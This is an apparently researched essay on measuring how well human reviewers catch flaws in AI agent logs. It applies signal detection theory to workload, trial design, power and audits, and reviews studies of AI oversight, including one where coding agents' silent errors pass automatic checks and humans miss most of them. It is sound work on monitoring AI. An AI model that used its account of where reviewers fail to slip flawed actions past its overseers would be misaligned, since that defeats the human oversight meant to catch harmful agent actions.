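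A single question about difficulty takes seconds to answer. MeasuringU prefers it as a quick measure and is unsure that six scales are worth the extra effort. Reviewers can also answer it every few minutes, which would show when the load peaks, for instance whenever a long command appears. A rating at the end of the shift blends the peak with the average and the total. None of these ratings show how many more items a reviewer could handle.

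Physiological measures don't interrupt the work. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Karolus and colleagues, 2023) describes how high workload changes breathing, skin conductance, blood flow and eye behaviour, which sensors can record in real time. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, so a display with a dark background could seem more demanding than a white one even if the workload is the same.

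Heart measures are no easier to interpret. Researchers commonly treat a steadier interval between heartbeats as a sign of high workload, but Matthews and colleagues mention studies in which harder tasks made the interval more variable. They also describe work in which workload ratings and the readings from five kinds of sensor were largely independent of one another. A team can use a change in pupil size or heartbeat to decide when to look more closely at what a reviewer was doing. The team would have to calibrate these measures against actual performance before using them to estimate how many more items the reviewer could handle per hour.

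### Reading detection and workload together

With the same pace and the same rules for flagging, a trial of a new display can produce four combinations:

| | Lower workload | Higher workload |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | The display probably does some of the work | Reviewers may have achieved the gain through extra effort |
| Same detection | Reviewers have capacity to spare, or they check less | The display costs more for the same result |

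NASA-TLX is slightly biased towards showing lower workload when detection improves, because reviewers who believe they did well give a lower mark on its performance scale. If that mark falls from 40 to 10, the raw score falls by five points even if the work is just as demanding. The team should check whether the workload is still lower without that scale.

When detection improves but workload rises, the gain may not last. Reviewers may manage the extra effort for a twenty-minute trial and give up on it halfway through a shift. They might also have caught as many flaws with the old display if they had tried as hard. If workload rises and detection does not improve, the new display seems worse than the old one, though reviewers who are still learning where everything is may need to be measured again after a few weeks.

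The same detection with lower workload is the hardest result to interpret because, as Hart and Staveland note, people can lighten a heavy load by dropping tasks or lowering their standards. In the earlier highlighter example, reviewers who read only the highlighted actions catch just six fewer flaws per log than those who read everything. Chance could easily produce that difference, and these reviewers would surely report a much lower workload. Unless the team also checked the hit rate on unhighlighted flaws, it would wrongly conclude that the display had freed capacity.

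Babaei and colleagues describe a common view that people perform best at a moderate workload and get worse when they have too little to do, so a very low workload isn't a goal in itself.

### Adding items until detection fails

The most convincing way to show that reviewers have spare capacity is to increase their workload until they have none left. The team first sets the lowest hit rate and the highest false-alarm rate it will accept, then gives reviewers more actions per hour, in steps, until one of the rates crosses its limit. The highest pace at which both rates stay within their limits is the effective throughput for inspection.

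Suppose the limits are a hit rate of at least 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05, and the two versions of display C give these invented results:

| Actions per hour of inspection | List on screen: H / F | List from memory: H / F |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.74 / 0.05 |
| 72 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.05 |
| 90 | 0.71 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.06 |
| 120 | 0.62 / 0.07 | 0.48 / 0.08 |

At 60 actions an hour, the versions look identical. Reviewers can handle at least 90 an hour when the list is on screen, but they reach their limit soon after 72 when they have to remember it.

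Reviewers need to see enough flaws at each pace to give a reliable hit rate, H. With 100 flaws, the standard error of H is about four percentage points, so a fall from 0.74 to 0.70 could well be due to chance. The order of the paces should also vary between reviewers. If everyone works at the fastest pace last, a drop in performance caused by tiredness will look like overload.

When a test adds to reviewers' workload, it should add the kind of work the team plans to give them. Babaei and colleagues cite research in which people coped differently with a second task than with a harder version of the first. If the plan is for reviewers to watch two agents at once, the test should add a second feed, because speeding up the log would measure how they handle a different kind of load.

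Each step should also last about as long as a normal shift, because people can keep up almost any pace for a few minutes. Effort ratings help show whether a pace is sustainable. If reviewers rate their effort at 65 when they inspect 60 actions an hour and at 90 when they inspect 72, while the hit rate H stays at 0.74, they are meeting the standard by using up their reserve. A team that required 72 an hour every day would probably see the hit rate fall within weeks.

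## Designing a test that separates a real gain from a moved criterion

A trial can distinguish display B from display C if it uses items of known status, gives every reviewer both displays, and includes a condition in which reviewers use the old display but are told to flag more readily. Vendors have little reason to add that last condition.

### Items of known status

Before the trial, someone has to establish which actions in the test log are flawed. Radiologists call this the reference standard. The people who set it need more time than the reviewers will have, and better access, for example to the changed files. They should not rely on either display.

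Suppose a team instead labels as sound every action that reviewers passed with the old display. If 10 of the 900 "sound" actions are really flawed and reviewers catch them with display C, those 10 correct flags count as false alarms. F rises from 5.0% to 6.1%, and the measured d' for C falls from 2.29 to 2.19. This error lowers a new display's measured d' most when the display reveals flaws that the old one hid.

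The test log also needs enough flaws of each kind to estimate a separate hit rate for each. An overall hit rate of 0.74 could mean that reviewers catch nearly all wrong file paths and hardly any excessive permissions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same principle to software that marks suspect areas on medical scans. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) restates the legal requirement that test data include enough cases from every important subgroup to estimate performance there.

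The share of flawed items in the test should be as close to the real share as the team can manage. The FDA concedes that a field test under real conditions may not be practical when a disease is very rare. The team should use the same share in every condition and tell reviewers the same thing about it each time.

### Both displays for every reviewer

Reviewers differ in ability and in readiness to flag, so each of them should use both displays. But nobody should see the same action twice, because they might remember it. The team therefore divides the items into two logs, X and Y, matches them as well as it can for kinds of flaw and difficulty, and assigns reviewers at random to four groups:

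| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old display, log X | New display, log Y |
| 2 | Old display, log Y | New display, log X |
| 3 | New display, log X | Old display, log Y |
| 4 | New display, log Y | Old display, log X |

If log Y is harder, it affects both displays equally. Practice and tiredness also cancel out. Learning that carries over in only one direction does not. Reviewers who learn with display C where flaws tend to occur may look there with the old display too, which makes the old display seem better than it is. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this, but it means comparing different people.

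The same rotation works with three conditions. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) tested an AI agent for interpreting genetic data in three scenarios, each with 15 professionals and 45 cases. Each person judged nine cases: three unaided, three with the chatbot DeepSeek and three with the agent. Every case came up once in each condition, each time with a different person. Three cases per condition are too few to estimate one person's hit rate with any precision, but the comparison is balanced across the 15 people.

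For every action, the review software should record the reviewer's decision, confidence and inspection time, plus the follow-up time after a flag. In *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, Gallas (2022) recommends collecting the yes-or-no decision before the confidence score, with written instructions and a scoring guide. Gallas would not ask for probabilities, because they carry "too much baggage" and the scores only have to rank the cases. The inspection clock should stop at the decision, or the time spent on ratings will make the display look slower than it is.

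### The old display with a new instruction

In the third condition, reviewers use the old display and try to flag more readily. If their hit and false-alarm rates match those achieved with the new display, the new display did not improve discrimination.

The instruction has to bring the reviewers' false-alarm rate close to the 10.6% under B for the results to be directly comparable. "Flag more" could produce a rate of 7% or 20%, so it helps to give reviewers a target. With B, they flagged 169 of 1,000 actions, compared with 105 before, so the instruction could be to flag about 17 in every 100, starting with the most suspicious. Alternatively, the team can use a milder and a stronger instruction to get one false-alarm rate below 10.6% and one above it, then draw a straight line between the two results in z-units to estimate the hit rate at 10.6%.

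This control measures how many flaws reviewers using the old display catch at B's false-alarm rate, so it needs no assumption about the spread of the evidence. They would catch 74 flaws in 100 if the spreads are equal, and 69 if the z-ROC slope is 0.6. A team would need about 1,300 flawed actions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

An instruction can change how long reviewers take and how well they decide, as well as their criterion. The airport screeners described earlier took over four seconds longer on harmless bags when they had to be stricter. Peters and Scharlau expected people's decisions to improve when they were told to stay sceptical of AI advice, but the decisions got worse. So the team has to measure the instructed reviewers' times as well as their rates. If these reviewers slow down, the extra time gives them an advantage that B's reviewers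 lacked, and the team should repeat the comparison with a time limit. Similarly, if a new display takes longer to use, the team should add a condition in which reviewers have that much time with the old one.

People told to flag readily in one session may also keep doing so in later ones, even the next day. It is safer to give that instruction to a separate, randomly chosen group, or to hold the sessions on different days and check the first sessions separately.

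### From counts to coefficients

In a trial like this, one reviewer may see only ten flawed actions with each display. At a long-run hit rate of 0.74, a reviewer has a 5% chance of catching all ten, and among ten reviewers there is a 40% chance that at least one will. That reviewer's d' is then infinite without the repair that adds 0.5 to each outcome count. In terms of rates, this log-linear correction, which *Do expectations shape interoceptive perceptions across body domains?* credits to Snodgrass and Corwin (1988), is

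H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound items + 1)

In *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, for example, 24 hits out of 24 become 24.5/25, or 0.98. The analyst should correct every reviewer's rates for every display, because correcting only the perfect scores treats reviewers differently according to their luck. The correction is still crude. Ten hits out of ten become 0.955, and z(0.955) is 1.69, far above the z of 0.64 for a true hit rate of 0.74.

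A regression on the single decisions needs no correction as long as the pooled rates are not 0 or 1. Let "flawed" be 1 for flawed actions and 0 for sound ones, and let "display" be 1 for the new display and 0 for the old. The probit model is

P(flag) = Φ(b0 + b1·flawed + b2·display + b3·flawed×display)

where Φ reverses the z-transform and turns a position back into a share. For a sound action on the old display, only b0 remains, so b0 is z(F). A flawed action adds b1, which is therefore z(H) − z(F), the old display's d'. The new display shifts z(F) by b2 and z(H) by b2 + b3. The difference between those shifts is b3, so b3 is the change in d'.

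| Coefficient | What it measures | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | z(F) with the old display | −1.645 | −1.645 |
| b1 | d' with the old display | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| b2 | Shift in flagging of sound items | 0.40 | 0 |
| b3 | Change in d' | about 0 | 0.39 |

*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (Vuorre, 2017) explains how to fit such models. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) applies them to guesses about romantic interest at speed-dating events and gives the change in c as −b2 − b3/2. As before, this is −0.40 for B (with its false-alarm rate rounded to 0.106) and about −0.20 for C.

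The meaning of b2 depends on how the analyst codes the items. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) uses −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. With that coding, the display coefficient is the change in c with its sign reversed, so display C would get 0.20 instead of 0. A reader who assumed 0 and 1 would wrongly conclude that display C made people flag sound actions more readily.

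The instruction to flag more readily on the old display gets its own pair of coefficients. Its b3 is 0 when the spreads are equal and −0.16 when the slope is 0.6. In the second case, a b3 of 0 for B is a gain. The test of B should therefore be whether its b3 exceeds the instruction's at a similar false-alarm rate, not whether it exceeds zero.

### Reviewers and items are both samples

The counts so far have pooled the reviewers as if they were one person. Suppose there are two, both with a d' of 1.90, but one flags 1% of sound actions and the other flags 20%. They catch 33% and 85% of the flaws, respectively. Averaging their rates gives H = 0.594 and F = 0.105, for a pooled d' of only 1.49. If a new display showed both reviewers the same written standard for flagging, and they settled on the same threshold, the pooled d' would rise to 1.90 although neither had become better at telling flawed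 actions from sound ones.

Random effects account for differences between reviewers and between items. Each reviewer gets a deviation from every coefficient, so in the model some reviewers can flag more, some can discriminate better and some can benefit more from the new display. Each item gets a deviation too, because some sound actions look odd to everyone. The model assumes that the deviations follow normal distributions and estimates their spread. It also pulls the estimate for a reviewer with little data towards the average, which keeps a lucky ten out of ten from producing an extreme d'.

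Leaving out the item deviations can make a result look much too certain. Zloteanu and Vuorre built artificial data, resembling a real experiment, in which 106 people each judge 40 videos as lies or truths. The estimated d' is close to 0, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If the 4,240 judgements were independent, the interval would be only about ±0.08. The videos are the likelier source of the extra width, although Zloteanu and Vuorre attribute it to differences between judges. The judges' d' would need a standard deviation of nearly 2 to have this effect on an average over 106 people. Similarly, a team that has 50 reviewers read the same 20 flaws gets 1,000 judgements but learns little about the next log, because it has tested only 20 flaws.

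*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that a result should hold for other people and other stimuli, and recommends models with random effects for both as the best protection against false positives.

Radiologists pursue the same goal with multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, in which several readers judge many cases and the analysis accounts for the variation among both. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that the results then generalize to the populations of readers and cases. The Obuchowski-Rockette method, a common choice, starts with an accuracy measure for each reader with each device, such as the area under the ROC curve. It then runs an analysis of variance that allows for correlated errors, since the readers all saw the same cases. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, health authorities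 often expect a fully crossed study, in which every reader judges every case with every device. That requires a gap between readings long enough for readers to forget the cases.

The area under an ROC curve built from confidence ratings does not depend on the signal and noise distributions having equal spreads, so a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis of these areas is a useful check on b3. It cannot replace the regression, because the area does not measure where the reviewers set their threshold.

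### How many flawed items

Take the simplest case, with 100 flawed and 900 sound actions per display and every decision independent. The variance of z(H) is approximately

H(1 − H) / (n·φ²)

where n is the number of flawed items and φ is the height of the normal curve at z(H). The same formula with F and the number of sound items gives the variance of z(F). For the old display and C, the four variances are:

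| | Old display | Display C |
|---|---|---|
| z(H), 100 flawed items | 0.0161 | 0.0183 |
| z(F), 900 sound items | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

They add up to 0.0443, and the square root of that, 0.21, is the standard error of b3. C's gain of 0.39 therefore has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.80. The gain is real in this example, but a trial of this size has only a 46% chance of finding it significant. A vendor who tested only the hit rates would find the rise from 60 to 74 significant at the 5% level, but the result would be just as significant for display B.

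For 80% power, the standard error has to fall to 0.39/2.80 = 0.14. That takes about 230 flawed and 2,100 sound actions per display. At 60 seconds per inspection and five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 120 hours for the two displays and roughly 70 more for the instruction control.

Over three-quarters of the variance comes from the flawed actions, so adding sound ones hardly helps. Even with unlimited sound actions, the standard error would still be 0.19. Replacing some sound actions with flawed ones works better. With about 380 flawed and 620 sound actions per display, the standard error would fall to 0.15 if the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same. They probably would not, because reviewers tend to flag more readily when flaws are common. If only one action in 100 were flawed, 80% power would require about 180 flawed and 18,000 sound actions, or 300 hours of inspection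 per display.

These figures are too optimistic if the gain varies between reviewers. If its standard deviation across people is 0.3 and six reviewers take part, the variance rises by 0.3²/6 = 0.015, and the power of the larger trial falls from 80% to about 56%. With six reviewers, the standard error could not fall below 0.12 however many actions they reviewed, so the team would have to recruit more people.

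For a real design, Samara recommends simulation. The team chooses plausible values for d', c, prevalence and the differences between people, generates many artificial datasets, fits the planned model to each, and checks how precise the estimates are. Samara's example tracks the precision of the intercept, b0, but a trial of displays should track that of b3.

### When the difference is not significant

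With the original 1,000 actions per display, B's change in d' is about 0, with a standard error of 0.21. Its 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.40, which includes the whole of C's gain. Failing to detect a change does not show that B leaves discrimination unchanged, because a small enough trial will miss a change of any size.

Samara's worked example shows how easy it is to read too much into uncertain differences. Two simulated groups differ by −0.14 in d', with an interval from −0.80 to 0.49, and by 0.30 in c, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.64. The tables rightly describe both differences as uncertain, but the text concludes that the groups differ in criterion and not in sensitivity. That conclusion is true because Samara generated the data that way, but the intervals alone would not support it.

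To show that two displays are practically equal, a team has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, and show that the interval for the difference between them lies entirely within that margin. The 90% interval is the usual choice, and it limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. Zloteanu and Vuorre use a margin of ±0.1 in d' as an illustration, but they call it arbitrary and advise basing the margin on theory or practical needs.

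For a display, a team can base the margin on how many extra flaws reviewers would have to catch to justify the display's cost. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising the old display's d' by 0.1 adds about four hits per 100 flaws, and raising it by 0.2 adds about seven. A team that would pay only for seven or more can set the margin at 0.2. If B's true effect is zero, the team then needs about 910 flawed and 8,200 sound actions per display for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, four times as many as it needs to detect C's gain. Halving the margin to 0.1 quadruples the number of actions needed. The team must choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it could always pick one wide enough to show equivalence.

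In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), researchers planned a study this way to show that a computer model judges scan resolution much as people do. In a pilot, the difference in the share of correct answers was 0.053. For their chosen margin, four readers would have to judge at least 640 cases, each seen by only one reader.

### Seeded flaws and the catch-trial study

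Few logs contain 230 known flaws, so most trials will have to seed some. Seeded flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because reviewers often miss the flaws that nobody would think to invent. An inserted action may also leave traces, such as an odd timestamp, and a display that shows timestamps prominently would then score better because it exposes the seeding. It is better to reuse natural flaws from old logs and to include some untouched natural flaws for comparison. If reviewers catch 90% of the seeded flaws and 60% of the natural ones with the old display, the seeded ones are too easy.

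Seeding also changes how reviewers behave. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether this change could be useful. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third resolves disagreements. They compared a laboratory version of this system with one in which a single observer reads each image. Single reading halves the number of images per observer and leaves time for "catch trials", extra images that always contain a target. Chen and Howe added about five catch trials for every seven test images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Observers knew about the extra images and got feedback only on those.

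Each of the two experiments had 34 participants, 14 of them as first observers and 20 as reviewers of the observers' decisions. In the first experiment, they looked for a faint letter T in visual noise. In the second, they looked for blurred discs that imitated malignant tumours and tried to ignore sharp-edged discs that imitated benign ones. Hits and false alarms came only from the test images. The table gives the odds, from a resampling analysis, that each measure was higher with catch trials:

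| | Letters | Discs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9.1 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.0 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| d' | 3.2 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

In both experiments, the odds were 11.4 to 1 that the criterion was looser. With the discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, while d' stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but advised against one.

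The study does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the two systems also differed in feedback and in how they combined decisions. With catch trials, a target counted as found if either of two reviewers agreed with the observer, while the double-reading system had only one reviewer for disputed images. A second chance to confirm a target raises hits and false alarms even if nobody's criterion moves. The study also does not test whether seeded flaws are easier to find than real ones, because its inserted targets looked just like the real targets.

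Still, the result fits the research on rare targets, so the earlier warning about hit rates from trials with many flaws also applies to seeded flaws. Sensitivity may not carry over perfectly either, since Chen and Howe cite studies of cytologists and baggage screeners in which bursts of frequent targets both raised d' and loosened the criterion.

The kinds of seeded flaw matter too. In an experiment by Wolfe's group, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. If all the seeded flaws are wrong file paths, reviewers may become more willing to flag wrong file paths but no more willing to flag permission problems.

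### Auditing what reviewers cleared

In live use, a missed flaw looks like any other cleared action until it causes trouble, so a team that tracks only its flags cannot calculate a hit rate.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the cleared actions. Suppose that in a month with 10,000 actions, reviewers using the old display raise 1,050 flags, of which 600 are correct. Auditors examine 400 of the 8,950 cleared actions and find 18 flaws, or 4.5%. That implies reviewers missed about 400 flaws across all the cleared actions, for a hit rate of about 600/1,000 = 0.60.

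The 95% interval for the share of cleared actions that are flawed is wide, from about 2.5% to 6.5%, which corresponds to hit rates from 0.73 down to 0.51. The 400 audits take 33 hours at five minutes each, yet they barely exclude C's hit rate of 0.74. Auditing can therefore catch a serious failure after a display goes live, but it can rarely replace the controlled trial.

The sample has to be random. If auditors pick the cleared actions that look most suspicious, they find more flaws per hour but can no longer estimate how many flaws the reviewers missed, unless they know each action's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Lijo recommends applying the same audit to work done with and without the tool, after the work is finished and without telling the auditors which is which. For a log, this means hiding from the auditors which display the reviewer used and what the reviewer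 decided. The sample should also mix cleared and flagged actions, because auditors who see only cleared actions know that someone has already judged them harmless.

A clean audit is weak evidence of a low error rate unless the sample is large. Lijo calculates that it takes about 3/q audits without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is at most q. A team therefore needs about 300 clean audits in a row to claim that no more than 1% of cleared actions are flawed, and about 3,000 to claim no more than 0.1%.

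### A decision rule

With enough items, display C passes the second step below, and if the spreads are equal, B fails the third.

1. Before the trial, write down the smallest gain worth paying for, the highest false-alarm rate the team can follow up and the inspection time it can afford. Check in a pilot that seeded flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones.
2. Compare the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the inspection time between the displays. If the interval for the change in d' lies above zero and neither false alarms nor inspection time rose, the new display improved discrimination. Go to step 5.
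3. If hits and false alarms both rose, compare the new display with the instruction control at the same false-alarm rate. If the interval for the difference lies inside the equivalence margin, keep the old display, and give the instruction if the extra flags are worth their cost. If the interval lies above zero and extends beyond the margin, discrimination improved. In any other case with a possible gain, the trial is undecided and needs more flawed items or more reviewers. If both rates fell, do the same with an instruction to flag less readily.
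4. If inspection took longer with the new display, repeat the comparison with equal time for the old one. Reject the new display if its advantage disappears.
5. If the new display highlights items, check the hit rate on flaws that it leaves unmarked. Reject the display if that rate is lower than the team can accept, whatever the overall d'.
6. Calculate effective throughput and detections per reviewer hour at the prevalence expected in real work, with follow-up time included. Adopt the display only if it still comes out ahead.
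7. After adoption, audit a random sample of cleared actions every month. Return to the old display if the estimated hit rate falls clearly below the level written down for effective throughput.

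## What tests of review interfaces and decision aids have found

In 2024, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker proposed treating human oversight of AI as a detection task. They argued that features of the task, the system and the person can change an overseer's sensitivity to errors or readiness to report them. They extended the idea from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires a standard of fairness to determine what counts as a hit or a false alarm.

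Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPING AN EYE ON AI*, describe three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that person and AI do better than either alone. For error detection to prevent harm, the errors have to be detectable, the overseer has to be able to spot them, and the available interventions have to work. Sensitivity and criterion don't measure whether interventions work, because a reviewer who flags the deletion of a backup an hour after it happened still scores a hit.

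Researchers have begun to test particular interfaces in this way, but few of them record everything that a claim about throughput needs.

### A faster interface with a lower criterion

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave people sets of 16 words from a word-association puzzle full of misleading cues and asked whether a particular theme was present. Their analysis covers 290 people in the UK, randomly assigned to five conditions. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and uncertainty cues, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used a "hypothesis-driven" design, which let them explore the evidence but gave no recommendation. The recommendations came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without.

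| Condition | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion significantly. The condition had no significant main effect on d', and accuracy did not differ significantly. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because comparing accuracy would not reveal it.

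The baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very strict, so the recommendations moved people towards the midpoint between the curves but left them on the strict side of it. Whether this "bias" is harmful depends on how serious each of the two errors is. The "signal" was a theme in the puzzle, not a mistake by the AI, so a lower c means that people accepted a theme more readily, not that they became readier to object to the AI's advice.

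The averages also don't show how people used that advice. If people set a separate criterion for each kind of advice, as in the highlighter example, the overall c depends partly on how often the AI suggests a theme. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for cases with and without a suggestion would show whether people lowered their standard in general or only when the AI had suggested a theme.

The null result for d' is weak evidence that d' did not change. If five of the ten test puzzles contained the theme, one more correct "yes" could raise a person's d' by almost half a point. Benk and Miller give a standard error of 0.06 for each change in c. Since c is half the sum of two z-values and d' is their difference, the standard error for a change in d' should be roughly twice as large, about 0.12. A true gain of 0.2 in d' would then reach significance less than 40% of the time.

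This also affects the finding about c. To explain all of the 0.20 fall in c with display C, d' would have to rise by 0.39. The experiment would probably have detected a rise that large, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. Hit and false-alarm rates for each condition would show whether it does.

People given the plain recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per decision (125 decisions an hour), the shortest time of any group, while people given the hypothesis-driven design averaged 48.5 seconds (74 an hour), the longest. Accuracy was similar and the criteria differed by only about 0.10, so the recommendation probably allowed higher throughput than the hypothesis-driven design on this task.

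It is much less clear that the recommendation raised throughput above unaided levels. The unaided group's average time was between those two extremes, so the saving could range from almost nothing to 40%. Part of the gap may also exist because the hypothesis-driven design slowed people down by making them work through its tools. That group's d' improved most between training and testing, and a longer experiment might have favored that group.

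Speed is also a poor measure of review when an aid supplies answers, because someone who copied every recommendation without reading the puzzle would have been right 70% of the time after a second or two. Benk and Miller did not vary the time allowed, so the designs can't be compared on how accuracy changes with time. They asked people about cognitive load but did not report the results.

They conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d' but did not differ in c. However, this result concerns people's overall criteria. Showing that expertise gives no protection would require comparing how far the recommendations moved the criterion in experts and in novices, and all the participants were lay people.

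### Fewer false flags in less time

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to real monitoring work. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, a US court can rule for the company by default. Court staff first have to check that the filings meet the legal requirements, for example that sworn evidence supports the amount owed and that the company sued in time. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff spend about four minutes on a case, and a case file has about 55 pages.

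The researchers built an assistant, based on a large language model, that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its explanation to passages in the filings. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student had 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 real cases, taking up to ten minutes on each. Both groups saw the same checklist. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained annotators, who did not use the assistant.

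With the assistant, accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points (6.0%), and time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds (25.9%), which implies a drop from about 49 seconds to 37.

Worledge and colleagues do not calculate d' or c. For each of the seven requirements they report precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, which is another name for the hit rate. Together with the number of defects and the accuracy, that is enough to reconstruct the counts for all 1,428 decisions in each group:

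| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects flagged (of 89) | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements flagged (of 1,339) | about 144 | about 76 |
| Hit rate H | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.92 | 2.59 |
| Criterion c | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 32% | 50% |

Hits rose and false alarms fell, so a change in the criterion cannot explain the result. The d' values are only a rough summary because they pool seven requirements of different difficulty. The aided reviewers also worked faster, checking about 35% more requirements per hour of inspection, with error rates no higher than those of the unaided reviewers.

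Counting the time spent investigating flags would increase the gain, because the aided reviewers raised fewer flags. At five minutes per flag, as in the log example, the unaided reviewers would make 1.8 detections an hour and the aided reviewers 2.8.

The fall in false alarms is much better established than the rise in hits. Six of the eight extra hits come from a single requirement, that the company must not request more in the default judgment than in its original complaint. There, reviewers caught 11 of 18 defects without the assistant and 17 with it. Worledge and colleagues themselves warn that the small number of defects limits what the recall figures can show. (They describe the change for this requirement as a difference of one or two cases, but their own rates imply six.)

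The court seems to have few false alarms to reduce. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, it rejected none over the requirements in question, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Law students with a checklist and more time flagged defects far more readily. To help the court, the assistant would therefore have to increase hits, and the result for hits rests on few cases.

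Most of the gain also came from the assistant itself. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was 88.4% for unaided reviewers, 92.6% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for reviewers with the assistant. Copying all of the assistant's answers would therefore have achieved four-fifths of the improvement. Reviewers added about one percentage point to the assistant's accuracy, a difference that Worledge and colleagues note was not statistically significant.

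To assess reliance, they looked at cases in which the assistant was wrong. Aided reviewers still caught most of its mistakes, but for most requirements they judged slightly fewer of these cases correctly than unaided reviewers did. The losses were small compared with the gains from correct advice. Even an ideal user does worse when the aid is wrong, as the earlier highlighter example showed, so some loss does not prove careless reading. A team worried about dangerous omissions needs the hit rate on defects where the assistant had marked the requirement as satisfied, but the analysis combines those cases with ones in which the assistant objected to something sound.

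The ten-minute limit could have affected both rates, because any requirement a student had not finished by then counted as satisfied. If unaided students ran out of time more often, this rule lowered both their hits and their false alarms. That might explain some of the difference in hits, but it would have made the difference in false alarms look smaller than it was.

The experiment could not show which part of the assistant helped, because the aided group received recommendations, explanations and links to the evidence together. Another group that saw the relevant passages without a recommendation could have separated the benefit of finding evidence faster from the benefit of being told the answer. Reviewing time fell by 30 to 34% on the four requirements with the clearest time savings and extensive document searches, which suggests that the links helped.

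### Flaws that an automatic check had passed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) analysed 36 participants who each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it made a silent error that the checks missed. In one silent error, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before they handed the work over.

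They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The automatic check acts as a highlighter, and a silent defect is a flaw it leaves unmarked, so this result is close to a measurement that evaluations of highlighting displays should include but seldom do. But nobody worked without the check, so the experiment cannot show whether a passing result made people less careful.

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. They recognised the other 30 defects and fixed 26 of them, and they resolved two more by other routes. The hit rate for noticing a defect was therefore about 45%, somewhat higher than the rate for resolving one.

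Participants were confident whether or not they had succeeded. On a five-point scale, their mean confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. A team that hopes to draw an ROC curve from reviewers' confidence should check in a pilot that the ratings vary with item quality, because if reviewers rate almost everything 4 or 5, the curve will have hardly any usable points.

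Tasks with resolved defects took 10.8 minutes on average, and tasks with missed defects took 5.8. The 10.8 minutes include the time participants spent correcting the code and testing it again, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of inspection would have caught the missed defects. Across tasks, more time did not go with more detections either. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the task with the lowest success rate (8%) and 6.1 minutes on the one with the highest (75%).

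In the second round, after participants had seen their first results, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. The same number did some extra checking as before, but their checks were better aimed. They might have learned where to look for such defects, or they might have become more suspicious of all the code. Distinguishing these explanations requires the false-alarm rate on the 72 tasks with correct code, for instance how often participants reported a defect or "repaired" working code. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report this rate, so neither d' nor c can be calculated.

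The same uncertainty affects their finding about visible failures. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. A visible failure may briefly lower the criterion, which would also make people object to correct code more often.

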